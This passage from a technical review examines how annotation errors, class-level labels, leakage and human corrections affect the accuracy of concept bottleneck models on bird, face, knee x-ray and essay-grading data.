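For the first, they built quizzes of ten photographs on sparrows and on shorebirds. Participants typed a species name or picked it from galleries of the possible answers, 37 for the sparrows and 32 for the shorebirds. One group was made up of paid workers on Mechanical Turk, and the other of volunteers who used eBird, a service where birders record their sightings, and who found the quiz through its Facebook page. The paper distinguishes these skilled amateurs from the professionals at the Cornell Lab.

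The birders made a quarter to half as many errors as the workers. They were also faster, taking a median of about 8 seconds per picture compared with the workers' 19. Even a majority vote of ten workers was wrong on more than 30% of pictures in the 37-way task, and was less accurate than a single birder's answer.

This is a real example of the voting failure described earlier. People who can't tell two sparrows apart tend to make the same mistake on the same picture, and Van Horn and colleagues conclude that simple averaging does not converge on the right label. They say a method that estimates each worker's skill would probably do better, but doubt that it could make up such a large difference.

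The result was very different in the other task, where workers and birders marked whether each of 11 parts was visible and where it was. The two groups did about equally well on individual pictures, since knowing birds doesn't help much in finding a part such as a wing. The paid workers tended to be faster.

A CBM's concepts fall somewhere between the two tasks. Answering "Is the wing black?" takes little more than finding the wing and looking at it, so a crowd worker might do almost as well as a birder. Choosing between an all-purpose and a cone-shaped beak, or between buff and brown, requires a vocabulary that birders have and most workers lack. The need for expertise probably varies by concept, so the workers' error rate of more than 30% shouldn't be applied to attributes, and the part task doesn't show that attributes need no expertise.

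Requiring strong agreement among workers can discard many correct pictures, as the filtering of the Flickr results shows. For 40 of the species, experts judged 5,257 of 6,475 search results to be correct. A rule that required three workers' votes kept 5,002 of the 6,475, and a rule that required five kept 1,277. Most of the pictures that only the three-vote rule kept were probably correct, since that rule kept fewer pictures than the experts judged correct. A researcher who kept only the concept labels on which all annotators agree could run into the same problem, because the remaining labels would be cleaner but would describe the easy photographs.

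### Concrete and ambiguous attributes

In the audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues found that workers' answers match the class-level labels more often for overall colour and size than for fine details of shape or attributes of the tail. The attributes that match less often are also those that workers most often couldn't see, so a low match for tail shape may reflect hidden tails, difficult words or both.

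Photographs of faces offer a comparison with attributes familiar to everyone. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) checks the labels in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no attributes such as "bald" and "wearing a necktie". It takes 12 attributes on which manual annotations agreed at least 95% of the time, settles the remaining disagreements by consensus, and compares the results with the dataset's own labels.

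Over 43% of the faces that CelebA labels bald were not bald by this standard, while only 0.41% of its "not bald" labels were wrong. Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference. If 2% of the faces were labeled bald, for example, about 98.7% of all the baldness labels would be right, even though nearly half of the positive ones would be wrong. Someone correcting a model with such labels would do little harm by setting "bald" to 0 but a great deal by setting it to 1.

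The errors are surprising because people can agree on these attributes when they look carefully. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* suggests that unclear definitions may have caused some of them, since nobody specified how much hair a bald person may have. For neckties, necklaces and earrings, the original annotators may have seen the whole photograph, while the people who checked the labels saw only a cropped face. The paper presents these explanations as speculation, because nobody outside the original project knows how the labels were made. Both could also apply to birds, because people can disagree about where even a concept with a short, ordinary name begins, and two people who see different parts of a scene can give different correct answers.

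### Two radiologists for the grade, one for the bone spurs

Expertise should remove the mistakes that come from not knowing the vocabulary, but experts can still disagree about borderline cases. The Osteoarthritis Initiative supplied the knee x-rays for the first CBM experiments, and its protocol shows that the organisers expected radiologists to disagree about such cases. Koh and colleagues describe how the study handled these disagreements.

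| What the radiologists assessed | Readers | Disagreements that led to a further review |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity grade, 0 to 4 | Two | One reads 0–1 and the other 2–4, or they differ on the direction of change between visits |
| Narrowing of the joint space | Two | They differ on the direction of change between visits |
| Bone spurs, hardened bone and other features | One | None |

When one radiologist grades a knee 1 and the other grades it 2, a third radiologist reads the image, because grade 2 is the usual threshold for arthritis on an x-ray. If the third reading matches either of the first two, it becomes final. Otherwise, all three meet and agree on a grade.

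Now suppose the two readings are 2 and 4. The readers are further apart, but both place the knee above the threshold. Unless they also disagree about whether it has improved or worsened since the last visit, no third reader looks at it, and the study keeps the more senior radiologist's grade. This rule is reasonable for a study of who has arthritis and whether it is progressing, but it means the stored grade can differ from the other reader's by two full steps, on a scale where Koh and colleagues' models had an average error of about 0.4.

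The rule for joint space has the same gap. Two radiologists may disagree about how narrow the space is without prompting a review, as long as they see the same direction of change. Some of the stored values for narrowing also include a fraction, such as 1.2 or 1.4, that records how a knee changed over time. Koh and colleagues removed the fractions because nobody could work them out from a single x-ray. A radiologist who corrects a model from one image has less information than the readers who made the labels, much as a birder has less information than a table of species contains.

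This dataset contains only single readings of bone spurs, so nobody can calculate how often two radiologists would agree on them. It therefore has no measure of human error for the features that a radiologist is supposed to correct in the standard example.

For patients who never reached grade 2, the dataset contains assumed zeros instead of readings of these features. Koh and colleagues found that the concepts therefore could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so they merged the two grades. If a radiologist noticed and entered a slight bone spur in one of these patients, the test would count her as wrong because her entry differed from the assumed zero.

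They also removed eight features that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, including cysts, calcified cartilage and worn-away bone. If a person sees one of these in an x-ray, the model has no matching concept for them to correct, as with the colour red in birds.

### How closely a second radiologist would have to agree

The knee models were much less accurate on concepts than the bird models appear to be. Koh and colleagues scaled the concept values to a standard deviation of 1. The independent model's scores had a root mean square error of 0.53 against the stored values, about half of the typical variation between knees.

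This figure allows a rough calculation of what a second radiologist would need to achieve. Suppose that she and the original reader use the scale in the same way, with the same average and spread, and that r is the correlation between their readings. The root mean square difference between the two is then

√(2(1 − r))

This difference is smaller than the model's 0.53 only if r is above about 0.86. If the two radiologists' scores correlated at 0.8, they would differ by 0.63, and replacing the model's scores with hers would move them further from the stored values.

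For graded features, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. This kappa equals r if the weights grow with the square of the difference and the same assumptions about the two readers hold. So the second radiologist would need a weighted kappa of about 0.86 with the first before her corrections improved this model's concept scores on average. The threshold is an average over ten concepts and would differ by concept.

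The stored labels are less misleading here than in the bird test. The first reader's random mistakes add equally to the measured errors of the model and the second radiologist. If all three make unrelated errors, the comparison still ranks the model and the second radiologist correctly, although both look less accurate than they are. A radiologist who falls short of 0.86 would then in fact be less accurate than the model. This could happen because a network trained on thousands of readings can average out individual readers' random mistakes.

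The ranking becomes unfair if the model has picked up the original readers' habits. Suppose those readers tended to record even faint roughness at the edge of a bone as a spur. The model learns to do the same and matches the stored values, while a radiologist with a stricter standard appears to make mistakes. Agreement between two readers from the same study wouldn't reveal the problem if they had trained together and shared the habit. Detecting it would require readings of the same knees by radiologists from elsewhere, or a better reference such as a scan that shows the bone directly.

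## Experiments that add errors to labels and corrections

When a crowd worker and the CUB labels disagree about a bird's wing, researchers usually can't tell which is wrong. They can avoid this problem by adding a known number of errors to labels they treat as correct. They can add the errors to the labels a model learns from or to the corrections it receives afterwards.

### Flipping the labels a model learns from

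Park and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on training labels, in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They started from the class-level labels for CUB's 112 concepts and independently flipped each label of each training picture between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability. They also tried giving pictures random species names at the same rate, but flipping the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as doing both.

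Their main models were independent CBMs with a linear second stage, like those of Koh and colleagues. For the last column of the table, they replaced every predicted concept with its correct label before the model chose a species.

| Training labels flipped | Concepts right | Species right | Species right after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
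| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the model still gets more than five in six concepts right but identifies the species of only one bird in 25. Newer networks don't prevent this. At the same flip rate, a model built on ResNet-18 identified 0.9% of the birds correctly, and one built on a vision transformer identified 1.7%. Guessing at random among the 200 species would get 0.5% right.

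Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. Label errors generally did much less harm than on CUB. The model identified 86.5% of the animals correctly after training on clean labels, 82.3% with 20% of labels flipped, 77.1% with 30% and 41.9% with 40%. Its concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.5% to 75.3%. The difference from CUB is probably because 85 attributes separate 50 kinds of animal more easily than 112 separate 200 kinds of bird, many of which look alike.

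### How a small loss on concepts ruins the species

When concept accuracy falls from 96.5% to 85.4%, the average bird has about 16 wrong concepts instead of 4. The lower accuracy is also close to what a model would score by marking every attribute absent, which would be 80% to 85% if 15% to 20% of the labels were "present". Park and colleagues compare concept accuracy with random guessing on yes-or-no questions, which makes 85.4% look more informative than it is.

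The model filters out much of the noise. At a flip rate of 40%, each training picture has about 45 wrong labels out of 112, but the model gets only 16 concepts wrong on an average bird. These remaining errors are very unevenly spread. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average for all 112, and about 23% of concepts meet this definition. Some concepts would always fall by more than the average, but the gap between the two groups is surprisingly large. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 98.6% on the other concepts and 39.6% on the susceptible ones, which is worse than tossing a coin. These figures imply that about 15 of the 16 wrong concepts on an average bird are susceptible ones.

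Park and colleagues suggest that these concepts are more ambiguous in meaning. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because the labels were flipped at random, regardless of meaning. Rarity may matter more. If 100 of 1,000 pictured birds have an attribute and 40% of its labels are flipped, 60 of those 100 birds keep the label "present" and 360 of the other 900 gain it. Only one in seven "present" labels is then correct, compared with 93% of "absent" labels. A model that learns little from such data can easily default to "absent", which is correct for most birds but wrong for every bird that has the attribute.

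This would explain an accuracy below 50% on one group of concepts and almost perfect accuracy on the rest. It is an inference, though, and Park and colleagues weighted the training loss to offset the shortage of positive examples, which should have weakened the effect. They do report that flipping made rare and common concepts look alike, with most concepts marked present about 2,000 times at the 40% rate. They add that this may have kept the model from learning rare but informative concepts. Similar concepts were also susceptible when they repeated the flipping with different random seeds, so the pattern was not due to chance.

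The species prediction also depends most on the susceptible concepts. For each species, Park and colleagues took the five concepts with the largest weights in the second stage of the cleanly trained model. In 189 of the 200 species, all five were susceptible. Five concepts drawn at random would all be susceptible about once in 2,000 draws. Rarity could account for this overlap too, because an attribute that few birds have is useful for telling species apart.

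They then followed the weights of one species, Le Conte's Sparrow. At a flip rate of 20%, its most important concepts kept roughly their order. At 40%, these concepts lost most of their influence, and concepts that had mattered little replaced them. The trend is more trustworthy than the concept names, which include "iridescent breast" and "orange upper tail". Neither colour is among the 112 concepts listed in PyTorch Concepts, so some names may belong to other columns of the data.

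### A second stage that adapts to the errors

Wrong concepts only partly explain the collapse. An independent model's second stage can't adapt to the first stage's mistakes, so Park and colleagues also trained sequential and joint models, whose second stages can adapt.

| Training labels flipped | Independent, species right | Sequential, species right | Joint, species right | Joint, concepts right |
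|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 59.3% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

At a flip rate of 30%, the sequential model correctly identifies twice as many birds as the independent model from the same concept scores. The scores still contain a good deal of information about the species, but the independent model's second stage has not learned to use it.

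The joint model looks the most robust if one checks only the species. With 40% of labels flipped, it still identifies half of the birds correctly, but its concept accuracy is far lower than if it had marked every attribute absent. Its concept scores are right about as often as the flipped labels were, as one would expect if the model had memorised the flips. The scores must still carry information about the species, because the second stage uses them to identify the birds, but they no longer reliably indicate the attributes they are named after, so a person reading "black wing" on this model's list would learn very little about the wing.

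*Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) later found the same split between concept accuracy and task accuracy in models trained with 30%, 60% or 90% of their concept annotations corrupted. At 60%, concept accuracy fell substantially, but several models' task accuracy stayed close to its level with clean annotations. This can happen because, when 60% of the labels for a yes-or-no concept are flipped, a model can learn the concept with its meaning reversed and still use it to reach the right answer. Wrong annotations did more harm overall than missing ones, so an annotator who is unsure may do better to leave a label blank than to guess.

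### How much later corrections repair

When every predicted concept is replaced with its correct label, any remaining mistakes come from the second stage. The last column of the CUB table therefore shows how accurate the second stage is on its own. That stage kept most of its accuracy after training with 10% to 30% of labels flipped. With 40% flipped, it identified only 53.1% of the birds from correct concepts, fewer than the cleanly trained model identified without any corrections.

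Nobody would correct 112 concepts per picture, so the results for ten corrections are more relevant. In those tests, Park and colleagues corrected either random concepts or the ones the model was least certain about.

| Training labels flipped | No corrections | Ten random concepts | Ten most uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.7% |

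At a 20% error rate, ten well-chosen corrections raise the model's accuracy above that of the clean model without corrections, but leave it five points below the clean model with ten corrections. At 40%, ten corrections barely improve accuracy.

Corrections are even more efficient when they target susceptible concepts. In these tests, where every correction was right, correcting a single highly susceptible concept raised species accuracy by about 10 points at flip rates of 20% and 30%, and correcting fewer than five was often enough to match the uncorrected clean model. This is good evidence that a few concepts cause most of the loss. But the procedure isn't usable in practice, because finding these concepts requires a second model trained on clean labels, and the alternatives that Park and colleagues propose recover only part of the loss.

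### Deliberately wrong corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the effect of wrong corrections in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022). A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes on a mixture of the two weighted by the concept's predicted probability. A correction replaces the mixture with one of the vectors. Training applied such corrections to a random quarter of the concepts so that the model would learn to respond to them.

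One experiment compared concept embedding models (CEMs) with ordinary concept bottleneck models (CBMs) and with a hybrid model whose bottleneck also contains units with no assigned concept. It set randomly chosen concepts to the wrong value, on CUB and on faces from CelebA, and measured how quickly task accuracy fell. Ordinary CBMs lost accuracy fastest. CEMs lost little after a few errors, but more as the errors accumulated. The hybrid model's accuracy hardly changed, whether the corrections were wrong or right.

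That last result suggests a general difficulty, because a model that doesn't respond to corrections will look very robust to wrong ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that CEMs tolerate errors because even the wrong vector carries information about the species. Researchers use the term "leakage" for information about the answer that passes through the bottleneck but isn't part of what the concepts mean. Leakage protects against careless corrections, but it also means that changing "black wing" to "absent" doesn't fully remove the black wing's influence on the model's prediction. On CUB, the ordinary CBMs that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained independently gained more than CEMs from correct values but lost accuracy quickly with wrong ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) likewise finds that models with better-organised internal evidence for their concepts respond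 more to both correction and corruption.

In a linear second stage, the reason is simple. If a person changes concept j from ĉⱼ to c′ⱼ, the lead of species k over species l changes by

(w_kj − w_lj)(c′ⱼ − ĉⱼ)

where w is the weight of the concept for each species. The formula is the same whether or not the person is right. A wrong correction can even have more effect than a right one. If the model correctly scores "black wing" at 0.95 and someone sets it to 0, the value moves by 0.95. If the model is unsure, at 0.4, and someone correctly sets it to 1, the value moves by only 0.6.

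The size of the weights also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) tested classifiers after pushing up to half of the concept scores to the wrong side of 0.5. A classifier that uses a weighted sum of the scores lost more accuracy than one that compares the whole list of concepts with a typical list for each class. The paper suggests that a weighted sum amplifies errors in heavily weighted concepts.

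Park and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by giving up to 25 wrong corrections per picture to models trained on flipped labels. A few wrong corrections greatly reduced the accuracy of these models but only slightly reduced that of models trained on clean labels. They published these results as curves without exact values. The curves are hard to compare with the 2022 curves from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who changed whole groups of related concepts on CUB, averaging about four concepts at a time, while Park and colleagues appear to have changed concepts one by one.

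Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, report results for a different task, grading students' written answers. Their model scores seven or eight concepts, such as factual correctness and clarity, and computes a grade from those scores. They replaced the concept scores the model was most confident about with correct values, random values or deliberately wrong ones.

| Material graded | No correction | Right values | Random values | Wrong values |
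|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 70% | 75% | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Essays | 64% | about 70% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Reading comprehension | 72% | about 75% | about 28% | about 28% |

Setting concepts to the right values raised grading accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, and setting them to wrong values lowered it by about 34 to 44. If a teacher got the corrected concepts either all right or all wrong for each student, she would have to get them right for about 85% of the essays, 89% of the short answers and 94% of the reading answers to keep overall accuracy from falling.

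The test exaggerates the imbalance. A model is usually right where it is most confident, so many of the right values barely changed its scores, while most of the wrong ones replaced a good score with a bad one. Zhao and colleagues add that their second stage was trained on the model's own graded scores, which also limits the gain from exact values. The "right" values are themselves labels that two language models produced and three experts reviewed. Even so, the imbalance fits the break-even rule, under which an imperfect corrector can do more harm the better the model already is. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay people's corrections followed this pattern, lowering the task accuracy of an accurate model and raising that of an inaccurate one.

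### Corrections that turn hidden parts into missing ones

Although it was not designed as an experiment on errors, the standard test procedure on CUB makes wrong corrections because it sets the concepts of hidden parts to 0. Shin and colleagues measured the effect in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*.

They selected only pictures for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. But as they replaced more concepts, the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. The increase disappeared when they didn't zero out hidden parts. The starting error was probably low because the model had every concept right, so the increase doesn't mean that most birds were misidentified.

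For example, a Black Tern's wings are hidden in some pictures, and the program then sets "wing colour: black" to 0. The second stage has learned that Black Terns have black wings, so it takes the 0 to mean that the wings are some other colour. The other wing colours are also set to 0, which makes the problem worse because the list now describes a bird whose wings have no colour, and no training list for this species does that. Shin and colleagues conclude that the procedure should not set hidden concepts to 0. A person who can't see the wing could leave the model's score unchanged.

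This also means that published gains from "perfect" corrections on CUB may be too small wherever researchers kept the zeroing rule. Some of the oracle's corrections were wrong, and the errors followed a regular pattern because a picture that hides one wing colour hides all of them.

### How random flips differ from human mistakes

A flip rate of 20% is close to the 18% of labels on which CUB's crowd workers disagree with the class-level labels. However, the flips differ from human mistakes in ways that could make the harm from ordinary human error larger or smaller than the 20% row of the first table shows.

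A person choosing among six wing colours for a brown-winged bird might misjudge the shade and answer "buff", which changes two labels together and still describes a plausible bird. Flipping each of the six labels independently with 20% probability leaves them all unchanged only 26% of the time, and marks 1.8 colours as present on average. Many of the resulting labels describe wings that are both brown and yellow, or wings with no colour. People rarely give such answers, so in this respect the simulated labels are worse than real ones.

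Random flips are also easier to remove than human errors. Park and colleagues added them after the majority vote. If they had flipped 20% of the labels before it, a vote over 60 pictures would have removed nearly all the errors, and even at 40% only about 5% of the class-level labels would have been wrong. Human errors survive a vote when most annotators make the same mistake. Van Horn and colleagues found such errors in their sparrow quizzes, where a majority of ten workers still often chose the wrong species. CUB has only one worker's answers per picture, so it is unknown how strongly mistakes about attributes cluster in the same way. Similar colours and badly lit birds are the obvious cases to check for shared mistakes.

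Park and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may be related, but say they chose independent flips to isolate basic effects. They also tried three more structured kinds of error: scrambling labels within groups such as wing colour, flipping neighbouring concepts in the list together, and flipping concepts only in pictures that also had a wrong species name. The first two did about as much damage as independent flips, though they reduced concept accuracy slightly more at high error rates. For the third, they checked only whether uncertain concepts still tended to be the susceptible ones, which they did. These tests make the results more general, but the program still chose errors at random, so brown was no more likely to be mislabelled as buff than as yellow, and dark pictures were no more likely to contain mistakes.

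One of their smaller experiments comes closer to testing systematic error. They asked ChatGPT to label each species with CUB's concepts and trained a model on the answers. ChatGPT's labels agreed with the standard ones only 21.8% of the time. This figure probably measures the overlap among attributes marked as present, since random guessing would match about half of all yes-or-no labels. The model still named 68.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3% with the standard labels and 50.4% when a random 20% of the labels were wrong.

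The difference probably arises because the label errors are consistent. If every picture of a brown species is labelled "grey wing", the model can learn to score those wings as grey and still name the species correctly. The error then doesn't lower species accuracy until a person correctly changes the concept to brown, which moves the model away from the right species.

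## Experiments on labels shared by a whole species

Class-level labels can make true corrections harmful in the same way, because they are wrong wherever a bird looks different from most of its species.

### A concept list that gives away the species

After the majority vote, every American Crow in CUB has the same 112 concept values, and no other species has exactly those values. A model that recognises the species can therefore infer the concepts, and anyone with all 112 values can identify the species. Eight yes-or-no concepts allow 256 combinations, in principle enough to tell 200 species apart, so 112 concepts are far more than the minimum needed.

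Correcting every concept therefore amounts to giving the model the answer. When Shin and colleagues did this in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, the species error on CUB fell to 0%. The second stage's task is then easy. In an independent model, it trains on the labels of thousands of photographs, but with class-level labels those photographs have only 200 different lists of concepts, each matched to one species. Full correction gives the second stage one of the lists it was trained on.

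A few corrections reveal part of the answer. Shin and colleagues halved the species error by correcting 7 of the 28 groups of concepts when they started with the most uncertain, or 11 when they corrected groups in random order. A birder's description would also narrow down the species, which is a legitimate use of concepts, but the program takes its corrections from the row for the true species. Except where parts are hidden, the corrections therefore always match that species, however unusual the bird in the photograph looks.

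Full correction is much less effective on SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs of skin disease in which experts labelled each image separately. Shin and colleagues trained models to tell benign from malignant cases using 22 concepts. Even after they corrected all 22, the average error over the two classes was about 29%, compared with 50% for guessing. The concepts may not contain enough information to decide whether a lesion is malignant. This problem doesn't arise on CUB with class-level labels, because all images of a species share the same labels and the full set of labels identifies the species.

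### Naming a bird from one worker's answers

Saralajew and colleagues measured how well the labels of single photographs identify a species. They trained a linear classifier, a neural network with two hidden layers and a set of decision trees. Each received only the 112 values that one crowd worker recorded for a photograph, without the image. The neural network did best, classifying 37.5% of the test birds correctly.

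The table compares this with full correction on class-level labels, and with two models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on photographs.

| What predicts the species | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| The true concept labels alone | 100% | 37.5% |
| Joint CBM, from photographs | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| CEM, from photographs | 76.9% | 67.5% |

The models classify fewer birds correctly than the class-level labels would allow, but many more than the image-level labels would allow. With image-level labels, they therefore use information that the workers' recorded answers lack.

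Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a reference band and not a ceiling, because exceeding it isn't necessarily a fault. Workers make mistakes, so a model that predicted every concept correctly would have better information than the recorded answers provide. A yes-or-no label also discards detail. Two birds may both have a "grey wing", but an image model can score one wing as darker than the other. The classifiers were also limited by having only about 24 training pictures per species and none of the 200 attributes that Koh and colleagues removed. Discarding the answers that workers were unsure of didn't help, and keeping only the "definitely" answers lowered accuracy considerably.

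The figure is more useful as a warning about models that score much higher. A model whose concept scores contained only what the workers recorded should identify roughly 37% of the birds. One that identifies over 70% may be using legitimate visual detail or recognising the species in some other way, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

### Leakage, and the case that some of it is harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Task leakage occurs when the model's representation Ĉᵢ of a concept reveals more about the answer Y than the true label Cᵢ does:

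I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation of one concept reveals more about another concept than its true label does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Suppose a model scores "black wing" at 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. A person reads both scores as "present", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the two species apart. Rounding both scores to 1 would remove that difference. But with class-level labels, rounding doesn't hide the species, because the pattern of zeros and ones across all the concepts already identifies it.

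Saralajew and colleagues looked for such information with probes. They froze a trained model, then fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from its concept scores alone. For the CEM trained on image-level labels, the probe classified 52.2% of the birds correctly from the exact scores and 38.8% from the rounded ones, compared with 67.5% for the model itself. A probe on the internal vectors reached 68.6%, so the vectors contained the missing information, which a person inspecting the scores can't see.

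With class-level labels, the same kind of probe reached 69.7% accuracy with the exact scores and 69.5% with the rounded ones. Rounding barely lowers accuracy here because the yes-or-no pattern contains the species information. Saralajew and colleagues also compared the CEM's rounded list for each bird with the 200 species lists. On average, it differed from the nearest one in only about 4 of the 112 concepts, and choosing that nearest species was correct for 70.5% of the birds.

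Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing leakage, the aim of most research on it, is impractical when the concept list is incomplete and so misses some of the information in the image about the answer. If nobody listed "scales", a model limited to the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Shin and colleagues saw the same effect in synthetic data. When they hid half of the concepts, the error was still about 13% after they had corrected all the others.

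Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls leakage benign if the extra part of the representation supplies what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction replaces. To encourage both, training also penalizes wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values.

To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. An independent CBM correctly identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, trained with the added penalty and 500 extra units that stand for no particular concept, identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well as the CBM. It also responded to corrections, whereas the hybrid in the 2022 experiments on wrong corrections hardly did. The CBM and the new hybrid used the concepts similarly. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, close to the 4.5 shared by two CBMs trained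 from different random starts.

This is good evidence that leakage and correction can coexist. But the corrections came from class-level labels, so the experiment doesn't show that the hybrid would respond well when a person describes an unusual bird. The benefit also depends on an incomplete concept list. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that CUB's 112 concepts describe the species completely, while Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the concepts are complete with class-level labels but very incomplete with image-level ones.

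### Wing concepts that models read from the head

Even without extra units or hidden vectors, a score named "black wing" may depend on something other than the wing. Saralajew and colleagues investigated this with BagNets, which compute each feature from a small square of the image. They trained the networks on class-level labels and measured how well a probe could predict the species from the scores.

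| Area behind each feature | Concepts right | Species right, from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information in ordinary concept scores therefore seems to come from a wider view of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the probe's 43% accuracy is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. That match depends on the choice of 33-pixel squares, so it is less impressive than it looks. Smaller squares also make shapes and patterns harder to recognise, and changing the network may alter more than its field of view. Training the 33-pixel model to predict species as well as concepts raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

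Another advantage of a model built from small squares is that one can trace each concept score to the square that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues measured the distance from each concept's highest-scoring square to the body part named in the concept, using CUB's recorded part locations. They counted a hit if the distance was less than about 34 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. They included only concepts that the worker and the model both marked as present and whose part was visible.

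| Part named in the concept | Hits, class-level training | Hits, image-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The hit rate for head concepts is 4.4 times that for body concepts with class-level labels, but only 1.3 times with image-level labels. The low rates for bodies, wings and tails show that their scores seldom come from those parts. To find where the scores come from instead, Saralajew and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring squares, which were often on the head even when the concept described another part.

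The head is very useful for telling species apart, and with class-level labels all pictures of a species share one list of concept labels, so a model can use the head to predict every concept on it. Image-level labels weaken this shortcut, because two crows with similar heads may have different wing labels, but they don't remove it. Saralajew and colleagues ran a stricter test on concepts that share a description but name different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. The highest-scoring square was closer to the right part in 57% of cases with image-level labels and 52% with class-level labels, compared with 50% by chance.

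### Blurring the part that a concept describes

Ordinary CBMs and CEMs don't provide comparable maps of where a score comes from, so the head test covers only the small-square model. Saralajew and colleagues tested a CEM by blurring the part named in a concept and measuring how far the concept's score fell. If "black wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower the score more than blurring something else.

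Blurring the relevant part lowered the CEM's concept scores by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring an unrelated part lowered them almost as much, by about 0.031, and blurring a random area lowered them by about 0.017. But blurring the relevant part changed the species prediction in 19.4% of cases. The model's prediction depended on that part, but a person looking at the concept scores would have seen almost no change.

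The scale may explain some of this, because a probability close to 1 can barely move even when its logit falls a lot. The training labels also reward a model for keeping its score high when a part is hidden, since a crow whose wings are behind a branch is still labeled "black wing". The small-square model was trained on the same labels but responded more. Its scores fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, but mostly for concepts about the head. For concepts about other parts, they fell by only 0.135.

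These results matter for correction because the person and the model may be using different evidence. Suppose a person looks at the beak and changes "hooked beak" from absent to present. If the model's score for "hooked beak" has mostly tracked the species, a second stage trained on the model's scores has learned to use that score as evidence of the species. Her judgment about the beak is then used the same way, so the correction works when the beak she sees agrees with the species. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the evidence that a person would check, but didn't test corrections.

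### A truthful correction that causes an error

The majority vote labels every black tern as having black underparts, including the minority that are white below. Shin and colleagues found that a model can identify the species of one of these white birds correctly when it wrongly predicts black underparts, and can get the species wrong when it correctly predicts white ones.

The reason is easy to see when the second stage is linear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a white-bellied black tern has its underparts labelled black, and Black Tern leads Common Tern by 2 points. A birder changes the colour to white. This replaces the whole colour group, so two inputs change. Setting "black underparts" to 0 reduces Black Tern's lead by 1.5 points, and setting "white underparts" to 1 reduces it by another point. Common Tern now wins by half a point, so the birder's correction made the answer wrong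 even though it described the bird accurately.

If the model has correctly scored the underparts as white, the oracle instead changes them to black, and the species prediction becomes correct. The test then counts this as a successful intervention, even though it replaced a true value with a false one. Shin and colleagues add that for these birds, correcting the underparts lowers the species error only if the new value is the majority value.

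Shin and colleagues also describe how this could harm people. Suppose a model predicts occupations from photographs and uses race as a concept. If most physicians in its data are white, majority voting labels all physicians white, and the model may recognise an Asian physician only by first classifying him as white. They admit that the example may be exaggerated, but the mechanism is the same as for the tern.

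### What happens without the vote

The obvious remedy is to train and correct with image-level labels. When Shin and colleagues tried this on CUB, correcting concepts at random or starting with the most uncertain did not lower the species error at all. Correcting the model's largest concept errors first, which requires knowing the labels in advance, reduced the error somewhat, but it began to rise again after about ten corrections.

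The audit by Saralajew and colleagues suggests an explanation. Their CBM trained on image-level labels identified 58% of birds from its own scores, while the workers' labels alone were enough to identify only 37.5%. Replacing the scores with those labels may therefore remove more information about the species than it adds. This is an inference, because the two experiments used different networks, but it fits both results. Since some of the replacement values were workers' mistakes, the failure doesn't show how well corrections from a careful birder would work.

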